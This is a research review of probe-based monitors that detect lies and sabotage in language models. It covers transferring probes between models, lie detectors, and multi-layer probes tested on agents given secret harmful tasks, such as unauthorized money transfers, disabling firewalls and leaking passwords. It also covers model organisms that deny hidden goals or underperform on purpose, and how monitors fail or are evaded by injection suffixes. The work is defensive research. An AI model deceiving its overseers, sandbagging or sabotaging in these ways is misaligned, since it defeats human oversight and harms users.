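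When an operator already knows which danger to look for and has labelled examples, a trained classifier is usually the better choice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors for harmful text from individual neurons, which they chose without labels, partly using Jacobian lens readouts. The detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

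## Moving a monitor from one model to another

A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on, so the operator has to train it again when a developer releases a new model. Moving the old probe to the new model would save this work, especially if researchers could develop the probe on a small, cheap model and then use it on a large one.

Copying a probe's weights to another model usually fails, because two models can represent the same thing in different coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried it with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the copied probes did no better than guessing.

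Copying a monitor to another model can work when one model was trained from the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged, at the same layer, to each model's chat version and to a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A bigger concern is that, on another set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

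### Three ways to match activations

For unrelated models, an operator can run the same unlabelled texts, called anchors, through both and use them to match the activations.

One option is a learned linear map. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the old and new models' activations for a text, least squares gives a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ such that $h_A\approx Wh_B+c$. The old probe can then score the new model:

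$$w\cdot(Wh_B+c)+b=(W^\top w)\cdot h_B+(w\cdot c+b).$$

The result is again an ordinary linear probe, so running it takes no extra computation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps. If two models assign the same scores to every possible next token on every input, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. Real models only roughly agree on these scores, and most monitors use middle layers rather than the final one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

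Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. With the centred anchor activations as the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$, it solves

$$\min_R\lVert X_BR-X_A\rVert_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I .$$

The solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_B^\top X_A$. A variant handles models of different widths.

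Relative representations, from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, need no map. They describe each text by its cosine similarity to $k$ anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\dots,\cos(h(x),h(a_k))\big).$$

Every model then gives $k$ numbers per text, whatever its width, and a probe trained on one model's numbers can use another's.

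For example, suppose that model A places two anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a text at $(0.8,0.6)$. The text's relative representation, its cosine similarities to the two anchors, is also $(0.8,0.6)$. A probe flags a text if the first number is larger than the second, so it flags this one. Model B has the same geometry, but rotated by 90° and twice as large, so its anchors are at $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$ and the text is at $(-1.2,1.6)$. The probe would miss the text if applied to these raw coordinates. But the cosine similarities are still $3.2/4=0.8$ and $2.4/4=0.6$, so a probe on the relative representation flags the text in both models.

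The method fails if one model stretches a single dimension. Suppose model B instead triples the second coordinate, which puts the anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$ and the text at $(0.8,1.8)$. The similarities become 0.41 and 0.91, and the probe misses the text. A learned linear map could undo the stretching, but a rotation couldn't. Relative representations and Procrustes therefore rely on the two models placing texts at similar angles to one another.

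### Do models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations become more alike, even when their training data and objectives differ. They propose that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. If they are right, moving a monitor from one model to another should become easier as models improve.

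The main measure of similarity between two models is how many of each item's nearest neighbours they share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models on which captioned images are similar.

Some later evidence supports the hypothesis. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied language models each trained on a single language. A rotation fitted on news sentences could transfer facts, such as the capitals of countries, from an English model into models of five other languages.

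The main objection comes from Gröger and colleagues, whose correction for width and depth removed most of the growth in CKA but not the growth in shared neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend because it works on the most similar pair of layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they consider the question open.

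*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, across models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Some of the similarity between models must therefore come from their shared architecture, and that part wouldn't help a monitor. Transferring a probe tests more directly whether models agree on the property the monitor needs.

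### A deception probe across three model families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether deception probes transfer between three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The data cover 24 facts, each with an honest answer and a lie told as part of a role-play. Nyoma took activations at 65% of each model's depth and described them by their similarity to 48 neutral anchor prompts. Probes trained on one model and tested on another without retraining had a mean AUROC of 0.933 over the six pairings, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98.

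Nyoma also tested probes on a different type of lie from the one they were trained on. Some were trained on role-play lies and tested on a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false, and others were trained and tested the other way around. The mean AUROC was 0.821 when both the model and the type of lie changed.

These are good scores for a difficult transfer, but the sample is tiny. With 24 lies and 24 honest answers, a single AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.06. The pairings also reuse the same three models and the same few facts, so averaging over them reduces the uncertainty less than averaging over independent tests would.

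The prompts are a more serious problem. The role-play instructions made the prompts for lies longer than those for honest answers, so a probe could detect the length or the instructions rather than the lying. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87–0.90. But transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or inverted. The Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, which means its ranking reversed. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding. Even so, a probe that padding can reverse isn't ready to be used as a monitor.

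The change of format doesn't fully solve this, since both formats include an instruction to deceive. The probes may have learned to detect that instruction, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to. *Rift* is therefore some evidence that small models represent instructed lying in similar ways. It didn't test whether a probe can move from a small model to a much larger one.

### Larger tests of probe transfer

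In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared the methods on six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. They used the layer 60% of the way through each model and fitted the rotation on 600 ordinary sentences. The table shows AUROCs for the pairs among their first four models. The mean-shift probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations.

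| Task | Mean-shift, trained on the new model | Mean-shift, transferred | Logistic regression, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones with alarming words | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| True and false statements | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

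Mean-shift probes transferred best, although logistic regression often does better within one model. The low-variance directions that logistic regression uses to subtract noise correspond poorly between models.

The last row is the closest to monitoring for deception, because the label depends on what the model does and not just on the text. The same prompt may make one model give in to the user but not another. On prompts that pushed against the model's own view, nearly all of the mean-shift probe's loss came from cases where the two models behaved differently. An operator would therefore need labels for the new model's own behaviour.

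More flexible maps reproduced the anchor activations more accurately than a rotation did, but the probes worked less well with them. With 600 anchors, the typical AUROC was 0.88 for the rotation and 0.81–0.85 for the other maps. The ranking stayed the same even with 20,000 anchors.

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, it multiplies the least-squares estimate by $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the penalty per example. If $\mu=10$, a direction with a variance of 100 keeps 91% of its estimated size, and one with a variance of 1 keeps only 9%. A danger signal with little variance can therefore almost vanish while the overall fit looks excellent, whereas a rotation would preserve the signal's size.

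Bakker and Louizos used relative representations, joining all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring its angle to each anchor. This meant they didn't have to decide which layers correspond between models. In their safety test, the probe predicted whether a separate classifier would label the model's response unsafe. On two datasets, transferred probes scored 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the same model. They chose the source model for each transfer by how well its probe worked on other models, without using labels from the new model.

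Transfer to new model families was less reliable. On the same two datasets, scores fell to 0.630 and 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and to 0.575 and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. The first score in each pair is very uncertain because these newer models gave few unsafe responses. At the reported rates of 1.0–4.8%, a test set of 200 responses would contain two to ten unsafe ones.

When Alpman and Altun ran this all-layer method on their own four main tasks, it reached a typical AUROC of 0.712 with logistic regression, compared with 0.820 for a rotation at one layer. The matching method changed too, so the lower score doesn't show that the extra layers did harm. Joining the layers also gives those with larger activations more influence on the angle. Scaling every layer to the same length raised the score to 0.735.

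Combining several layers did help against an attacker. Alpman and Altun let an attacker try up to 20 suffixes to hide a prompt injection. The transferred single-layer probe caught 50% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and a four-layer ensemble caught 64%. A probe trained on the new model caught 83%.

An operator who still has the original labelled texts can usually avoid transfer by running them through the new model and training a new probe. Without those texts, labelling a few new examples may be enough. On the four main tasks, a transferred probe performed about as well as a probe trained on between 4 and 57 labelled examples from the new model. Transfer makes most sense when the original data are private or lost and the operator needs a monitor immediately.

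### From small models to large ones

Most attempts at transfer from small to large models have moved steering directions rather than probes. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted a linear map from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B and used it to transfer steering vectors, including one that made the larger model write about dogs. To check that the models' features were related, they compared layer 20 in both, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) paired layer 20 of the smaller Gemma with layer 33 of the larger, at almost the same relative depth, and transferred vectors that change the language of the response. It also transferred probes, but only between models of 70 million and 160 million parameters.

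*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns how several layers of one model correspond to several layers of another, instead of choosing a single pair of layers. It applies this mapping to both probes and steering vectors.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same width, without using a map between them. Both models became safer, which is surprising given the failure between Llama and Mistral. Models from the same developer may share more of their coordinates, but a swapped vector could also have an effect without meaning the same thing in both models.

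*VERS* (2026) made the largest jump in model size, mapping a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction shortened reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering worked about equally well at layers 22 to 30 but was too weak at layer 18.

*VERS* also tried to read the larger models through the small one, using a natural language autoencoder trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but this worked much less well. The autoencoder recovered 63% of the variance in the small model's activations, but only 33–39% for models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, and its descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. Successful steering is weak evidence that a monitor will transfer. A steering direction only needs to push the model roughly the right way, and researchers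 can tune its strength, whereas a monitor has to rank individual cases correctly.

### Better probes on large models and transferable probes

Lee and colleagues found that hallucination probes trained on larger models work better than those trained on smaller ones. This does not mean that a probe trained on a smaller model will keep working when it is applied to a larger one.

A probe moved from a small model to a large one should be compared with a new probe trained on the large model. Suppose that the separation between dangerous and harmless cases, $d'$, is 1.5 in the small model and 3 in the large one. New probes trained on each model would have AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.98. If the moved probe captures only half of the large model's separation, it also scores 0.86. Comparing it with the small model's probe would therefore hide the loss of half the available signal.

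A probe transferred from one model to another can fail even when the new model contains the signal it was trained to detect. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens, whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, but one transferred from another model scored 0.524.

Their most encouraging result on transfer between models of different sizes comes from multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the large model. On the small model itself, probes scored only 0.682, and probes transferred from the large model to the small one scored near chance.

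But the probe may have detected which option the model was about to choose. Bakker and Louizos found that this information transfers almost perfectly between models. A 70-billion-parameter model usually chooses correctly, so predicting its choice would also predict the right answer, while a 1-billion-parameter model is wrong too often for this to work. Such a probe would be useless for detecting deception, because when the model lies, the option it is about to choose is the false one.

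## Four multi-layer designs tested on lies and sabotage by agents

Training a new probe on every model avoids the problems of transfer but doesn't guarantee that the probe will work. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained lie detectors from scratch on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors did better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on model organisms trained to deny a hidden belief. All the probes in the study used a single layer, and Cooney and colleagues suggest multi-layer probes as a possible improvement. Four months later, FAR.AI's *Telling FIBS* tested four multi-layer designs, partly on the same organisms, and got much better results, though it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the extra layers.

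### Single-layer probes on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. They wrote 64 instructions of each kind, with motives for lying that included pressure, role-play and direct orders. They compared four detectors:

- Apollo's deception probe, trained on instructed pairs.
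- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which uses the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied.
- A classifier on the model's output probabilities, which measures how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which checks the model's answer and any written reasoning.

For both probes, the layer and the type of classifier were selected by a search on separate examples of instructed lying. The table shows results for eight of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing gives 0.5. The capability score is a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

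| Model | Capability score | Apollo's probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
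| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Across all the models, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. Capability isn't the same as size, and Apollo's probe did much better on the newer Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. The improvement seems to level off as capability rises. Apollo's probe averaged 0.79 on the ten models with a capability score below 20, 0.89 on the six between 42 and 46, and 0.88 on the five above 46.

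More capable models may also lie more consistently when instructed to, which would make the labels more accurate without strengthening the signal. The trend in the judge's results partly reflects which models write out their reasoning, since the judge did little better than guessing on Llama-3.3-70B and the older Gemma models, which don't.

Cooney and colleagues also reran Apollo's original experiment and found that the released code sets the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens in ordinary chat, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When the threshold was set on averages instead, the probe caught 73% of role-playing lies rather than 96%, but the original AUROCs did not change.

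### Beliefs that a model has learned to deny

A model that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues argue that many earlier model organisms may not meet this condition, because fine-tuning may have taught them a reflex or even changed their beliefs. They also had another model check Llama-3.3-70B's answers in the harm-pressure choice part of *Liars' Bench*, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels. Poor labels may therefore account for some of the low scores on that dataset.

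They built 13 new model organisms from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. One, for example, believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. For each type of organism, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They kept only the responses whose written reasoning showed the belief, then fine-tuned the model on them with the prompt removed.

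They checked that the belief went beyond the training examples by asking questions where it mattered only indirectly, such as a request for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B acted on the belief in 78% of these cases, and those built on Qwen3.5-27B in 60%. The organisms trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar questions.

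The table compares the detectors' median scores on these organisms with their scores on instructed lies by the same base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

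The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected organisms that state their beliefs in their reasoning.

Apollo's probe lost about as much balanced accuracy from a badly placed threshold as from worse ranking. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The probe's actual threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, gave only 0.52. The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC and reached 0.65, so its threshold carried over much better.

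Fine-tuning itself seems to have hurt the Did-You-Lie probe. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the gender prompt instead of training the belief into it, this probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while Apollo's fell to 0.50. Apollo's probe therefore fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

### A larger training set and a follow-up question

*Telling FIBS* differs from the earlier study in its training data as well as its probes. The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts include a false statement that the assistant should know to be false. In most transcripts, an assistant answers a question and then a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and either answer may be untruthful. Whether the last answer is false depends only on the transcript, so researchers can use the same labels to train probes on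 any model. The drawback is that other models or people wrote nearly all the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning.

The probes use a similar follow-up when they monitor an agent. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the agent's answer, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The monitor's score is

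$$s = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes}),$$

where $f$ is how strongly the probe rates the answer as false. If the probe gives 0.8 for "No" and 0.3 for "Yes", the score is 0.5. An unusual setting that raises both numbers by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, so the subtraction removes some of the false alarms that come from the setting alone.

### Four ways to combine six layers

All four designs use the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. Two are layer ensembles, and the other two process the layers jointly.

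The linear ensemble has a logistic regression on each layer. The network ensemble replaces each regression with a small network of 256 hidden units:

$$s_\ell = w_2\cdot\text{ReLU}(W_1h_\ell+b_1)+b_2 .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the network respond to combinations of features within a layer, such as one feature being present without another. The network can't respond to combinations of features from different layers. Both ensembles use only the last token of the answer.

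The covariance probe, adapted from code by Goodfire, measures how features vary together over the tokens:

1. At each token $t$, it scales the six layers' activations to the same size and joins them into one long vector $f_t$.
2. It projects this vector onto 64 learned directions, $g_t=W^\top f_t$, and computes their covariance over the $n$ tokens:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top .$$

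3. It adjusts $C$ slightly towards equal, uncorrelated variances and takes the matrix square root $S$, which makes large variances less dominant.
4. It computes 256 features $z_k=a_k^\top S\,b_k$ with learned vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$.
5. A linear classifier combines these features with the averages of 64 further projections.

To see what the covariance adds, suppose there are two projections. In one transcript, the tokens' values alternate between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and in another between $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both transcripts average to $(0,0)$, so a probe that averages over tokens gives them the same score. But the covariance of the two projections is 1 in the first transcript and −1 in the second.

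The axial probe is a small transformer that attends over tokens and layers in turn:

1. A learned projection shortens every activation to 256 numbers and adds a vector that marks its layer. This gives a grid with one row per token and one column per layer.
2. In each of four blocks, attention combines every entry with those of earlier tokens at the same layer, then combines the layers at each token.
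3. A summary entry at the last token, similar to CLAP's, produces the score.

Attending along one axis at a time saves computation. With 20 tokens and six layers, each block makes $6\times20^2+20\times6^2=3{,}120$ comparisons between entries. Comparing all 120 entries with one another would take 14,400.

| Design | Tokens | Where the layers meet | Parameters on Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last one | In the average of the probes' outputs | 25,000 |
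| Network ensemble | Last one | In the average of the probes' outputs | 6.3 million |
| Covariance probe | All in the last question and answer | Before the first projection | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | All in the last question and answer | In attention across layers | 7.3 million |

### Catching sabotage by agents

The researchers tested the designs in two simulated workplaces. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary task and, in half the runs, secret instructions to do something harmful as well. In one case, a user back from a trip asks the agent to repay friends, and the agent also schedules a transfer of 5,000 to somebody else's account, labelled as resort fees. In BashArena, agents do system administration, and the hidden tasks are to give a restricted user full privileges, disable a firewall, download malware or leak passwords.

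In each run, a language model marked the first action that served the hidden task. That action and every later one counted as positive, while all earlier actions and all actions in honest runs counted as negative. The nine agents are five sizes of Qwen3.5, three sizes of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that monitored the agents' visible actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. On the BashArena actions of Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 98.0% and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 97.6%, but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe caught 73% of the positives and Haiku caught 35%. On Kimi K3's actions, the probe caught 92% and Haiku caught 48%.

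On SHADE-Arena, text monitors sometimes did about as well as the covariance probe. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's positives, and the probe caught 64.5%. Providers' safety filters blocked many requests to some text monitors, which makes those monitors hard to rank.

The comparison between probes and text monitors isn't entirely fair. The text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which contains the hidden task, whereas the agent's activations can reflect anything in its context. But detecting the hidden task would not be enough for a high score, because actions before the sabotage count as negatives. For the mix of actions from Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, a detector that only identified which runs had a hidden task would have an AUROC of about 0.83. It would also be useless at a 1% false-positive rate, because it would flag the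 actions before the sabotage in those runs, which are about a third of all negatives.

On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.98 for both joint designs, 0.94 for the network ensemble and 0.89 for the linear ensemble. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on BashArena, where the joint designs scored 0.97–0.99 and the ensembles 0.73–0.85, whichever of three follow-up questions was used.

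The next table shows the percentage of SHADE-Arena positives that each design caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Agent | Linear ensemble | Network ensemble | Covariance probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.6 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (30B) | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super (120B) | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550B) | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
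| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

No design is best on every model. The joint designs caught about four times as much as the linear ensemble on Kimi K3, but a third less on Nemotron-3 Ultra. They can also differ from each other, as on Qwen3.5-397B, where the covariance probe caught 73% and the axial probe 50%. Each row rests on about 300 runs with sabotage (only 66 for Qwen3.5-2B) in 14 scenarios, so small differences mean little. The researchers left out the benchmark's other 12 scenarios, mostly because their actions are hard to label one at a time.

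The results for Nemotron-3 Ultra show the risk of choosing a design by how well it fits familiar data. On held-out FIBS transcripts, both joint designs scored above 0.997, while the linear probes averaged 0.969 per layer. An operator who had only those results would have chosen a joint design, even though both joint designs caught less sabotage.

False alarms also add up over a run. An honest run by Qwen3.5-397B had about 31 actions on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If each action had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of honest runs on SHADE-Arena and 54% on BashArena would trigger at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower both figures, but *Telling FIBS* warns that they may be a problem in realistic use.

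### More layers, more tokens or better training

All four designs use the same six layers, so comparing them can't show what an operator gains by going from one layer to six. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of processing the layers jointly, because the joint designs use more tokens as well. In the agent tests, the extra tokens are those in the added question and its one-word answer, perhaps one or two dozen in total. Each token can still provide a separate measurement of what the agent has done, because the model's attention connects it to the whole transcript.

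The number of parameters doesn't explain the result on Kimi K3, because the network ensemble had 11 million parameters in total, twice as many as the covariance probe, but did worse. Kimi K3 keeps earlier reasoning in its context, but that doesn't seem to explain the result either. When the researchers kept the Nemotron models' earlier reasoning too, the joint designs gained no advantage over the ensembles.

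Weaker training may have hurt the ensembles' performance. The researchers tried several learning rates, and all four designs did best at the highest one. The ensembles' errors were still falling at that point, so a higher rate would probably have improved their results. The researchers also chose the settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for every other model. On Kimi K3, the individual networks in the ensemble averaged an AUROC of 0.917 on held-out FIBS data with these settings, compared with 0.946 with the best settings. The linear ensemble already had the best available settings on Kimi K3, so reusing settings can't explain its deficit.

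Researchers could separate the effect of using several layers from the effect of using many tokens by training two more versions of the axial probe, one with a single layer and all the tokens, and another with six layers and only the last token. The second version would closely resemble CLAP. If this version did as well as the full probe, the extra tokens would be unnecessary.

The most direct comparison with single-layer probes uses seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for their Did-You-Lie probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. So better training data and other changes in method could account for up to 0.11 of the 0.19 improvement, and the axial design for at least 0.09.

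Even that 0.09 isn't due to layers alone. The axial probe used every token of the last question and the organism's reply, while the linear probes used only one token. The context also still included the organisms' reasoning, with the goal they were about to deny, and a probe that covers the whole reply can benefit from this much more than a probe on the final token. On the organism that underperforms in mathematics, the best single layer also beat the axial probe, by 0.79 to 0.70, although the researchers could identify that layer only in hindsight.

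### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

A text monitor can catch many of the lies in FIBS because the transcript contradicts them. The researchers therefore also tested lies that depend on what the model believes. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question in all ten attempts. It then received a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, the probe had to detect that it would have answered differently without the key.

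The joint designs consistently did better than the ensembles here. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, then applied it unchanged. On most models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe caught 53–97% of lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. With the reasoning removed, neither ensemble caught more than 42% of lies on any model. But on the two models with the fewest active parameters, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the joint designs flagged 20–97% of honest answers.

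Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On Kimi K3, with thresholds from FIBS, both joint designs caught every deceptive answer, while the network ensemble caught 43% and the linear ensemble 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The ensembles ranked the answers almost perfectly, but their thresholds were too strict. An operator could correct the thresholds using honest answers alone.

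### Hidden goals and the model's own answer

The model itself can also act as a lie detector. After a response, the researchers ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$s_{\text{self}}=\log p(\text{No})-\log p(\text{Yes}).$$

The self-report can reveal a lie even when the model doesn't admit to it. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 99% after an honest answer and 90% after a lie. It would claim to be truthful both times, but the score would rise from −4.6 to −2.2, so a threshold between the two would catch the lie. The self-report needs no training data and already draws on all the model's layers, so a multi-layer probe should outperform it to be worth training.

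The table compares it with two of the probes on eight organisms that falsely deny having a hidden goal. The controls are honest denials of goals the organism doesn't have. For this test, the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness. The last two columns show the percentage of lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate.

| What the organism hides | Linear ensemble, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial probe, caught | Self-report, caught |
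|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting requests that harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50 | 35 |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42 | 7 |
| Inventing citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37 | 28 |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17 | 43 |
| Underperforming in mathematics | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| Believing that the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48 | 74 |
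| Believing that the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25 | 61 |
| Steering business customers to one company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94 | 89 |

The self-report's median AUROC was 0.91, as good as the axial probe's. The linear ensemble's was 0.90, so attention over layers and tokens added very little. On this test, an operator could have skipped the probe and asked the model instead. Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B identified its own lies almost perfectly when asked. On the sabotage tests, however, the best probe for each agent caught more sabotage than the self-report did at a 1% false-positive rate.

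The self-report and the axial probe also succeed on different organisms. The self-report is much better at detecting hidden beliefs about the user's gender, and the axial probe at detecting flattery. Averaging their scores might therefore help more than adding layers to the probe.

The clearest failure was on the organism that underperforms in mathematics. The researchers suspect that it doesn't believe it has this goal when someone asks about it without context. Its reasoning tends to describe what its training made it do rather than what it does. When the preceding exchange contained an example of the organism underperforming, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. AUROC also rose on the other seven organisms, but by less. These results fit the explanation, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding wouldn't know which example to provide.

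The last organism in the table shows how much a belief can depend on context. Its system prompt labels each user as an enterprise or a free customer, and it recommends a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only to enterprise customers. The axial probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The low rate is arguably correct, since the goal is inactive with free customers, but an auditor who tested the organism only as a free customer would have missed the goal.

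### More data and larger models

More training data improved all the designs, but usually only slightly. The researchers trained probes of each design on 39,000 and on 153,000 transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. With the larger dataset, SHADE-Arena AUROC rose by between 0.0005 and 0.026 in 11 of the 12 cases, and by 0.175 for the network ensemble on Kimi K3. The ensemble's deficit on that model would therefore have looked much worse with a smaller dataset, and might shrink further with more data.

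Drawing 39,000 transcripts from 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by at most 0.005, although varied data had made a large difference to other deception probes. The 28 FIBS sources may be less varied than they appear, since 19 of them use the same pattern of an answer and a follow-up question.

That pattern is also simpler than most of what agents do. In November, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from many domains. Researchers can use it to train probes on agents' behaviour and to test how well the FIBS probes work on new scenarios as models get larger.

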